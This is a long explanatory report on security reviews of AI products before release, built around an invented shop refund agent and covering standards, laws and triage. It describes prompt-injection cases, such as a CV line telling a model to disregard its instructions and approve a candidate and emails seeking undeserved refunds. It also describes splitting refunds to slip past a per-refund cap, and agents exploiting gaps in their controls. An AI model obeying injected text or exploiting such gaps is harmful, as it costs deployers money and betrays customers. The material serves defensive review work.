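# Security review of AI products before release: guidance, practice and the controls actually in place

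## What a security review checks, and what AI adds to it

A security review is a structured check that a company makes before it releases software. Reviewers work out what an attacker could reach, which controls exist, and how much risk remains despite them (the residual risk). A control is any measure that prevents, limits or detects a security failure, such as a permission limit or a log. The review ends with the sign-off, in which a named person decides whether the product may be released with its residual risk and records the decision.

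An AI product is software in which a trained model does part of the work, together with the model's prompts, data, tools and accounts. Examples are chatbots that answer questions and AI agents, which choose their own steps and use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing records.

The example from here on is an invented product, a support agent for an online shop. It reads emails from customers, looks up their orders, and issues refunds of up to €200 without staff approval. A software firm (the developer) may have built the agent and the shop (the deployer) put it into use, or one company may do both.

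### The origin of the final review

Much current practice goes back to Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks attached to each phase of building software. On 15 January 2002, after a year of widely reported computer viruses, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's full-time staff a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the memo in full. A "security push" followed in the Windows division. Lipner reports in *Practical Assurance* that over 8,000 developers, program managers and testers took part.

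Microsoft's security push came late, when the software was already in testing. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) calls this timing a historical accident that Microsoft decided to keep. Around the start of 2003, the company added a last step before shipping, the Final Security Review, to answer one question: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to ..." The first review led Microsoft to change the default configuration of Windows Server 2003.

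A central security team, independent of the people who wrote the software, ran the review. The product team filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. Reviewers then checked whether the product team had been right to dismiss bugs it had first flagged as security problems. They also checked whether the software could withstand attacks that exploit vulnerabilities recently reported in similar products. For a major release, they added penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

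Nobody expected the review to find every remaining flaw. Lipner and Howard treat a penetration test that finds many bugs as evidence that earlier work failed, and they want the team to redo that work instead of patching the bugs and shipping. Their security team ranked threat modelling, the written account of who might attack a product and how, as the most valuable part of the lifecycle. They acknowledge that this ranking rests on opinion and anecdote.

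From the planning stage onwards, each product team also had a security advisor, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". In *Phase 5*, Microsoft's later guidance on releases, the advisor cannot start the final review until the team has finished its threat models, bug reviews and tool runs. The advisor then passes the product, passes it with exceptions that the team must log and fix in the next release, or refuses to pass it. If the team does not accept a refusal, the decision goes to executives with a written description of the risk. The records of a finished review are therefore a current threat model, a list of exceptions and a sign-off.

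AI products bring more people into the security review. SecurityWeek, reporting on Google's Secure AI Framework, lists business owners, cloud engineers, risk and audit staff, privacy specialists, lawyers and data scientists alongside security and development, and Google advises companies to form such a team at the start. One reason is that data scientists and machine-learning engineers, who build much of what is new in these products, know much less about security on average than conventional developers do, according to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. Another, according to Microsoft (2026), is that AI risks often begin in the business process or the user interface, which the SDL used to leave to other departments. For the support agent, this is a reason to include whoever handles refund fraud at the shop.

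The older process was also designed for software that gets finished. Lipner and Howard put the final review two to six months before completion, and the later guidance puts it four to six weeks before release. Cloud services now ship daily or several times a day, so Microsoft (2024) describes a "continuous" SDL in which automated tools measure security throughout development. AI shortens the interval again, because a model update or a new tool can change how an agent behaves between reviews. Microsoft still pairs its automated controls with reviews by people, and a shop about to let software pay out money for the first time still has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

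### The parts of an AI product

Conventional software has fairly clear trust boundaries, the points where a program starts checking input instead of trusting it. Microsoft argues that these boundaries collapse in an AI product because unsafe input can arrive through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, model updates, stored memory or outside services. A reviewer can still examine each component separately. Every component has both newer weaknesses and ones that a reviewer in 2005 would have recognised.

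| Part | In the support agent | An ordinary weakness | A weakness specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that drafts replies and picks the next step | A model file that runs hidden code when a server loads it | Poisoned training data that plants a behaviour for an attacker to trigger |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions on tone and refund rules | A password that someone left in the text | A customer who gets the model to print the instructions |
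| Retrieved data | Customers' emails and order records | A missing access check that shows one customer another's order | A sentence in an email that the model follows as an instruction |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds | A lookup form that passes malicious input to the database | A correctly formed refund call for money that nobody is owed |
| Identity | The account the agent uses in the order and payment systems | Stolen credentials | An outsider who acts with the agent's authority by writing to it |
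| Hosting | The servers that run the model and the agent | Weak access controls that let intruders mine cryptocurrency | Mass queries that let an outsider reconstruct the model |
| Suppliers | The model vendor, code libraries and outside tool providers | A vulnerable open-source library | Hidden instructions in the description of an outside tool |

Several of these entries come from *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande. The entry about suppliers concerns outside tools, which agents often connect to through the Model Context Protocol. Under this standard, each tool comes with a plain-language description. That description becomes part of the model's input, so whoever writes it can use it to steer the agent.

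In Microsoft's example of poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data of a model that checks people's identity, so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle. Anyone can then use the picture to pass the check. A code review would find nothing, because the code itself is correct.

The refund call in the table is probably the hardest entry for a conventional reviewer. Security tools are good at spotting malformed input and unauthorised accounts, but here the email is in fluent English, the agent has permission to call the refund tool, and the amount is under the limit. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classes such cases as tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool to harmful effect. Its list for agents (OWASP, 2025) separates this from the abuse of identity and privilege, where leaked credentials let an agent act far outside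 its intended scope. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks "excessive agency" third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates it with a recruitment system. The operator tells a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack succeeds if the model follows that line as an instruction instead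 of assessing it as part of the CV.

The same thing can happen at the shop. Suppose a customer emails to ask where a parcel is and adds that every reply must end with a rhyme about herring. If the agent's reply ends with one, no one is harmed, but an outsider has changed what the agent does. Someone could use the same method to request an undeserved refund.

Experienced web developers tend to assume they have met this problem before, as SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a field such as a search box, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. A reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the code.

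A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which includes both the operator's instructions and the customer's email, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give the operator's text priority, or run a detector over incoming mail. These measures make attacks harder, but none of them makes it impossible for the email to act as an instruction. Blocking known phrases is a particularly poor defence because an attacker can keep rewording the request. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is a tentative judgement about current models, and researchers are working on the problem, but a company that releases a product this year has to plan as if the judgement is right.

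It is also harder to confirm that a patch has worked. With ordinary code, a developer reproduces the bug, changes the line and runs the test again. A model can produce different outputs for the same prompt from one run to the next. Grzelak and colleagues point out that a few favourable runs therefore give less assurance than they would for ordinary code. Testing a sample of harmless inputs also cannot rule out that an untested malicious input would succeed.

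The remaining defence is to limit what a successful injection can do. David C proposes that designers treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component that someone with less authority can trick into misusing its own. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should therefore drop to that party's, a rule of thumb the post credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Someone who emails the shop has no right to read other people's orders or to pay themselves money. Under a strict reading, the support agent could look up the sender's own orders and propose a refund, but something other than the model would have to approve the payment. The shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to €200 without that approval. That may be a sensible trade-off, and the review is where somebody works out what it could cost the shop.

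How often attackers do this is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, although fairly few incidents have been recorded. OWASP cites EchoLeak as a real case, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data. The low count could mean that attacks are rare, or that few companies would recognise one, since a refund obtained by injection looks like any other refund in the payment log. The ranking shows what practitioners fear most and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

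### Product security and dangerous capabilities

Frontier laboratories also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm their models could help someone do to others, such as breaking into a company's network. These are easy to confuse with security reviews because both happen before release and involve simulated attacks. In one such evaluation, described on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, two frontier models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, completed a 32-step attack on an emulated corporate network without human help. The network had no defenders, so the result is limited evidence of how the models would perform against a defended one.

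A security review of the support agent checks how outsiders could use the product to harm the shop and its customers. The model doesn't need any hacking skill to cause such harm, since it can still send €200 to a stranger. A laboratory could also secure its chatbot well and still have built a model that knows too much about breaking into networks.

Capability evaluations and security reviews both deal with safeguards. If an evaluation finds a dangerous capability and the laboratory adds a filter to withhold it, security reviewers can try to get round that filter as they would any other control. The finding also makes theft more serious, because anyone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) gets the capability without the filter. If an agent has broad access to a company's systems, an attacker who injects an instruction can use the model's full skill on those systems.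 A deployer that swaps in a more capable model should therefore review the agent's permissions again, even if its own code has not changed.

### Documented, implemented and effective controls

A €200 limit on the agent's refunds is a documented control if it is written in the shop's security file. Microsoft's risk assessment for AI systems gives each control an objective, a statement of the threat and guidance on how to carry it out. For the refund limit, the objective would be to cap losses from wrongful refunds, and the threat would be an attacker who gets the agent to pay out a large sum. Good documentation helps reviewers, but it does not itself block a refund above the limit.

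An implemented control runs in the live product. How well the refund limit works depends a good deal on where it runs. The developer can write "never refund more than €200" into the system prompt. The limit is then live, but the model reads it as text in the same sequence as the attacker's email. Alternatively, the payment service can reject any larger refund from the agent's account. David C urges designers to rely on safeguards like the second, which work the same way whatever the model outputs. Grzelak and colleagues note that developers can test a fixed layer around the model separately, with ordinary predictable tests.

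A control is effective if somebody has shown that it stops or limits attacks. Suppose a tester gets the agent to request a refund of €201, and the payment service refuses it. The tester then gets the agent to request €200 ten times. If the service checks each request separately, it pays out €2,000, even though the limit has worked as written. A claim that a control works should therefore name the attack that the tester tried. It should also give the date of the test, because the product may change. If the shop later lets the agent issue store credit through a different service, a customer's email could get it to give out credit that the €200 limit does not cover.

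## Choosing what to review against: guidance, standards and law

A reviewer can't pass or fail the support agent's refund limit until somebody has written down what counts as a good enough limit. Reviewers of conventional software have long had coding rules, databases of known vulnerabilities and the SDL's task lists. Reviewers of machine-learning products had very little in 2020. By December 2026 they had many guidelines, codes, standards and drafts, nearly all voluntary, but specialists were still complaining that developers lacked guidance.

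### The complaint that guidance is missing

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. The researchers all worked at Microsoft and wanted to know how the SDL would have to change. At each organisation they questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Cybersecurity was the most common sector, with ten organisations.

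Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems and were looking for guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, which seems to include three government bodies that did not answer the question properly, but the share is close to nine in ten either way. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

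Many analysts also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch could already withstand attacks, probably because large companies had published them. Some organisations expected providers of rented machine-learning services to handle security. Deployers who make either assumption have little reason to look for guidance.

The sample left out startups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and favoured organisations with mature machine learning in security-sensitive fields. Those organisations were probably better prepared than most. The interviews are weaker evidence about guidance itself, because the headline finding combines guidance with tools, and a team that has never searched for advice can truthfully report having none. The interviews also predate the term "prompt injection". When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose data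 poisoning and none chose an attack on the supply chain, but those answers are little evidence of what a team building an agent needs now.

Six years later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues still write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that developers "often lack clear, practical guidance on defenses". The team came mainly from Irregular, a security firm, and RAND, a research institute. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for the field. Seven more experts rated how hard each priority would be to carry out. Individual specialists then wrote up the priorities from their own knowledge and experience.

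The sentence about guidance comes from one of those write-ups, which cites no survey for it. The write-up does cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 37% of organisations reported a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. That figure measures processes rather than guidance, and a company can have guidance without a process for using it. The 2026 complaint is therefore the opinion of experts who mostly had frontier laboratories in mind. It may be right about ordinary developers, but the workshop did not test that.

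Irregular sells red teaming and security assessments, and the team discloses that the firm could profit if companies adopted several of the recommendations, including those for more standards and audits. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias. The sentence about guidance supports a different proposal, a free public collection of security tools and advice, which the team does not list among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular.

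The experts scored this collection highest for cost-effectiveness. Its curators would mostly gather existing material, note what each item is good for, record when it was last reviewed and mark anything out of date. A short "Start here" section would serve developers without security training. The collection only helps if useful guidance already exists and developers have trouble finding or judging it, which is a milder problem than having no guidance.

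### Guidance published since 2023

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with partner agencies in other countries. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run systems somebody else built. The shop is in that position if it buys the support agent. The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025.

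The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then turned this work into a standard. It first published a 15-page technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). In December 2025 it issued a European Standard, EN 304 223, under the same title. ETSI (2026) announced the standard the following month as a set of baseline requirements for the whole life of an AI system. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), no earlier global standard had set minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain.

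EN 304 223 builds on the 2023 guidelines and the UK Code, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British technology trade association techUK. Much of the advice in the three documents is therefore the same, so they are not three separate sources. ETSI's related documents add to this advice. TR 104 128 explains how to implement the standard's requirements, and TS 104 216 covers how to assess whether a system conforms to them, which a reviewer needs to reach a verdict.

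In the United States, most of the work has gone through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of it is unfinished. NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. An overlay is a set of controls selected from such a catalogue, then adjusted and explained for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project and proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers.

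That was in August 2025. By December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The single-agent overlay, which would fit the support agent, is still only a proposal.

The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed the project in October but did not change its older documents, so anyone looking for the American guidance now has to search under both names.

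NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes that organisations use to plan their defences. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. A product review mostly concerns the first of these.

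NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an early draft, and it states that comments on it will feed into an "initial public draft". NIST (2026) circulated proposed changes before a working session in April, and a later session in May covered the profile's usability. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

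NIST took up agents later, asking companies and researchers in January 2026 how to secure them. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* distinguishes three cases: agents that meet hostile input, such as an injected prompt; agents that run on a compromised model; and agents that do damage without any attacker. NIST also asked how to measure an agent's security. In February it launched a wider programme to encourage industry standards, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

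In the same month, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). On 27 October, staff at NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten "tenets" for agent identity, drawing on those responses. A practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratory is still to come.

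Eleven days earlier, NIST, the NSA and CISA had published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers.

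Some of these practices belong in a review before release, despite their subject. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and want the work to begin only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. This last condition is close to a sign-off. The agencies also want developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls.

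Unlike the government agencies, OWASP's volunteers have written for testers. The *AI Security Verification Standard* lists security requirements that a tester can mark as met or unmet, sorted by how much assurance a product needs. The *AI Testing Guide* explains how to run tests.

### One requirement in three wordings

Nearly all of these documents include some version of least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access it needs. It is a good rule to compare across them because the damage that an email containing injected instructions can do to the shop depends on the support agent's permissions.

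Under the UK Code, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and should assess the risk of each. NIST's tenets, as summarized by Biometric Update, call for an agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for human involvement when the stakes are higher. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. The three agencies' practices, as National Law Review describes them, combine least-privilege access with single-use infrastructure and strict lists of permitted network addresses, which the agent reaches through a monitored gateway.

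| Wording | What a reviewer could do with the support agent | Does this give a pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions it needs (UK Code) | Compare the account's permissions with the agent's tasks | Yes for reading other customers' orders. No for refunds, because the shop decides whether they are one of the tasks |
| Permissions assessed for risk (UK Code) | Look for the assessment | Yes, but only for a documented control |
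| Temporary access (NIST's tenets) | Check when the agent's credentials expire | Only if they never expire, since the summary gives no longest permitted time |
| Revocable access (NIST's tenets) | Disable the account and have the agent attempt a refund | Yes |
| Permission separate from the agent's decision (NIST's tenets) | Find out where the €200 limit runs | Yes. A limit in the system prompt fails and one in the payment service passes |
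| People involved when the stakes rise (NIST's tenets) | Look at which refunds need staff approval | No, because someone first has to say what high stakes are |
| Permitted network addresses only (three agencies) | Have the agent contact an address that is not on the list | Yes |

A reviewer could therefore reach a verdict on a fair number of points, and some of those verdicts would be useful. Checking that permission is separate from decision would catch a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt. Disabling the account is a quick test for an effective control, and the result may surprise a shop that has never tried it.

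A reviewer could not use any of the wordings to decide whether €200 is too much, or to spot the flaw in a limit that caps each refund but not the total. A support agent could pass every row of the table and still have this flaw, because the payment service is on the list of permitted addresses and the agent has permission to use it.

Some of the requirements also fit the shop's product badly. Single-use infrastructure, which an operator throws away after each run, suits a laboratory test better than a service that answers customers all day. If the product fails to meet one of NIST's tenets, the shop may not be at fault, since NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Stopping a "confused deputy" attack, the kind that worried David C, requires four of the tenets together.

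The agencies' practices leave out prompt injection because they count an event as an incident only if the agent acted without instruction, and they treat an attacker's injected text as an instruction. If a customer's email tricks the agent into paying a refund, the agent has followed an instruction, so the event falls outside the definition. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this gap. He also objects that the monitoring practices cover the model, the machine and the network but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

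Mitiga's co-founder has a commercial interest in companies watching those accounts, but the objection holds for the support agent, because the payment service's own log of refunds is better evidence than anything the agent writes about itself. The agencies would probably answer that they were writing about a different danger, in which the agent itself causes the trouble. Guidance on attacks may follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guide and is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

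### Missing, too general or too little known

Companies have more guidance for reviewing AI products in 2026 than they had in 2020. A company that wants to review a chatbot can start today with EN 304 223, which is free to download. Guidance for agents is still partly missing. NIST was asking how to measure their security as recently as January 2026, and it has published neither the overlay nor the practice guide that would explain in detail how to set up an agent's account. A company that releases an agent this winter will have principles to work from but few worked examples from a standards body.

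The comparison of wordings gives more support to the claim that guidance is too general. Gekker and colleagues make the same point about standards. They observe that teams in the same company will read an ambiguous standard differently, and want requirements with measurable properties. They would replace a rule to "adequately protect" a model's weights with specific requirements for encryption, access controls and separated networks. A rule on monitoring would state how quickly a system must detect an attack and how many false alarms it may raise.

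But the wording is general because one standard has to cover both a shop's refund agent and a hospital's diagnostic model, and no single figure would suit both. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly because the products change every few months. Gekker and colleagues warn against rigid checklists that become obsolete, which is slightly at odds with their wish for measurable requirements. In its concept paper on agents, NIST leaves it to each organisation to assess threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact in full before adopting any measure NIST recommends.

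A standard could be checkable and still let the shop set its own limit, as it does for staff with a refund allowance. The standard could require the shop to decide how much it is prepared to lose to wrongful refunds in a day, enforce that limit outside the model, and keep the result of a test that tried to exceed it. A reviewer could then fail a shop that had set no limit, or one whose payment service paid out more than the limit.

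The claim that guidance is too little known has the weakest evidence. The 2020 interviews found little knowledge of attacks on machine learning, but they predate all the documents above. Gekker and colleagues refer to an absence of agreed-upon AI security standards, although ETSI had issued EN 304 223 in December 2025. They may not regard one European standard as agreement. The hundreds of people who responded to NIST's paper on agent identity were already following NIST's work, so their responses are not evidence about developers who have never heard of it. A survey asking developers which of these documents they had opened would provide better evidence than another round of expert interviews.

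Developers may also know the advice and not follow it. In an August 2026 post on identity practices for agents, NIST describes many of the difficulties as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Biometric Update gives the example of agents that work under shared or borrowed credentials, so nobody can tell afterwards who did what. Advice against sharing credentials is far older than language models. If a shop gives the support agent an employee's login because that is the quickest way to get it running, a new standard is unlikely to prevent this.

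On this evidence, the documents can help start a review but are too vague to complete it. For the support agent, the shop could reasonably start with EN 304 223 for the range of topics, NIST's tenets for the agent's account and OWASP's guides for the tests. It would have to set its own limits on money and describe the attacks those limits are meant to stop.

### What the law requires before release

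The guidance above binds a private company only when a contract or a law requires the company to follow it. For instance, a shop buying the support agent could require conformity with EN 304 223 in the purchase contract, and the developer would then have to provide evidence that the agent conforms.

Under EU law, once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not appear to have this status. Its entry in Estonia's standards catalogue lists "None" under directives or regulations. Following the standard may well make a product more secure, but a developer cannot rely on it for a presumption of legal compliance.

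The main laws that deal with AI or software security differ a good deal in whom they cover.

| Rule | Who must act | Security evidence before release | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers, which the Act calls providers | Risk management, technical documentation that covers cybersecurity, and a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
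| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing, protection of the model, and documentation that the authorities can demand | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A cybersecurity risk assessment, technical documentation and a conformity assessment | 11 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework that includes the security of unreleased model weights, and a report with each new frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
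| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A written safety framework | 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None that anyone can enforce | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules are the most explicit about attacks on models. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties by a year or more. The CV-scoring recruitment system in David C's example would fall under them. A refund agent for an online shop is not among the listed uses, so the duties and the delay make little difference to it.

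The rules for general-purpose models apply one level up, to the laboratory whose model the agent runs on. They give the shop some indirect protection, since the laboratory has to test the model against attackers and protect it from theft. Compliance with them does not show whether the shop has connected the model safely to its payment service. A vendor's compliance can easily encourage people to assume that somebody upstream has already dealt with security, an assumption Siva Kumar and colleagues encountered in 2020.

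The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a security review of ordinary software. Manufacturers must assess the risks, document how they have dealt with them and put the product on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Whether the Act applies to the support agent depends largely on how the developer delivers it. The Act would normally cover software that the shop installs, but generally not an online service, unless a product covered by the Act needs that service to work.

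The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will cause problems for any product built on a language model. If nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, every such product arguably has a known weakness when it goes on sale. Regulators could treat each working injection as a vulnerability, which would keep a lot of software off the market. They could instead ask whether the manufacturer has limited what an injection can do, and the refund limit in the payment service would then be part of the evidence.

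The first law that applies to a European shop is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018. It requires organisations that handle personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk, test their measures regularly and be able to demonstrate compliance. The support agent reads customers' emails and order records, so the shop needs evidence that one customer cannot access another's. The GDPR does not help with wrongful refunds, which lose the shop money but need not leak personal data.

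The two American state laws concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. California defines a large frontier developer by a very high threshold for training compute and annual revenue above $500 million, so an ordinary software firm falls far outside the definition. The laws cover product security mainly through the protection of model weights. Neither requires a deployer to review an agent before it goes live.

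President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on the day of the executive order on super intelligence. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could produce better evidence than a company's own review, depending on what the auditor may examine and publish. But the accord has no legal force, and a company that broke it would face embarrassment at most.

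If the shop buys the support agent as an online service, no rule in the table requires either company to show before release that the €200 limit works.

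## Deciding which releases are reviewed, and in how much time

The law largely lets the software firm and the shop decide whether the support agent gets a security review and how long it lasts. Suppose the firm also makes other AI products and ships 12 new products or major updates a month. It can't give all of them the scrutiny that an agent with access to money deserves. It therefore has to learn enough about each release, early on, to decide how much review time to give it.

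### From the inventory to the queue

A release enters review through the inventory, the company's list of the AI products it builds or uses. The support agent's entry would give its model and version, its suppliers, the data and tools it can reach, the account it works under, whether it is a pilot or a live product, and its owner. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), thinks the owner should be the business leader who approved the use. The head of security would be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. At the shop, the head of customer service would then be responsible for wrongful refunds.

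Nandakumara doesn't think a company needs a complete inventory before it starts. The list of accounts and access keys is a practical place to begin, because an agent can't do much without an account or a key.

The product team then answers a short set of intake questions. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree that Rafael Cavalcanti, chief data officer at the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built from such questions. The questions cover whether the product uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. The example comes from interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives.

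Those three questions would probably put the support agent in a high group, but they don't cover whether an outsider can get text in front of the model. Products exposed to prompt injection are better sorted by the data they reach, the actions they may take and their exposure to outsiders. The first two also match buyers' concerns. Decision-makers in Okta's *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* named leaked data most often, followed by excessive access, though Okta sells software that manages access.

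| Product | Data it reaches | Actions it may take | Exposure to outsiders | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customers' emails and order records | Refunds of up to €200 without approval | Anyone can email it | Full |
| Complaint summariser for staff | Customers' complaints and staff mailboxes | Sends email | Only staff use it, but customers write what it reads | Full |
| Product description writer | The public catalogue | Drafts text that staff publish | None | One day |
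| Staff handbook search | The handbook | None | None | One day |

Adding up the points for each column would be a mistake. An agent that pays out money based on strangers' emails is dangerous even if it reads nothing confidential, but a low score for data could reduce its total to "medium". High exposure combined with an action that could do serious harm should be enough for a full review.

Some signs suggest that companies have begun to sort releases by risk. Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, assessed 111 organisations and found a 12% rise in the number of teams that rank risks to decide where AI-written code may run, according to TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*. The starting number is unstated, and the finding concerns AI-written code, which may not contain a model.

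The product team benefits from a short review, so somebody else should check its answers on the form. For the support agent, a reviewer can compare those answers with the permissions the agent's account actually has.

### Changes that reopen a review

A sign-off applies to the product as it was on that day. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* describes security teams having to approve the network changes for every new model, data connection or API (an interface through which programs call one another). A security review should reopen for those changes and several others:

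- The developer switches to a new model or version, which may respond differently to attacks that the old one resisted.
- The agent gains a tool, such as the ability to issue store credit.
- It starts reading a new source, such as product reviews that anyone can post.
- Its permissions grow. The shop raises the limit to €500, say, or drops staff approval for some larger refunds.
- It reaches new people, as when a tool for staff opens to customers.
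- A supplier changes something the agent relies on, including the description of an outside tool.
- Someone gets past the controls, or publishes an attack that worked on a similar product.

AWS's interviewers advise companies to require human approval of agents' actions at first and to give agents more autonomy once they prove reliable, which the interviewers compare to a new employee's probation. Companies that follow this advice plan to expand an agent's permissions after launch, so they need to review it again after launch too.

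Most of these changes don't justify another full review. For a new model version, a reviewer might rerun the attacks from the last review and check that the payment service still rejects a refund of €201. A fixed expiry date on the sign-off also helps because some changes happen without a release. *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article on a survey by the identity-security company Delinea, reports that agents can inherit the permissions of whoever launches them. If that employee moves to the finance department, the agent may gain access to the accounts without a change to its code.

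### How fast products change

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so real improvements are somewhat less frequent. The lead has changed since then, and Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at the top in November 2026.

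The shop does not need to change models whenever a rival vendor takes the lead, but even a single vendor releases new versions quickly. According to Epoch's data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and three successors by 28 May 2026, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days.

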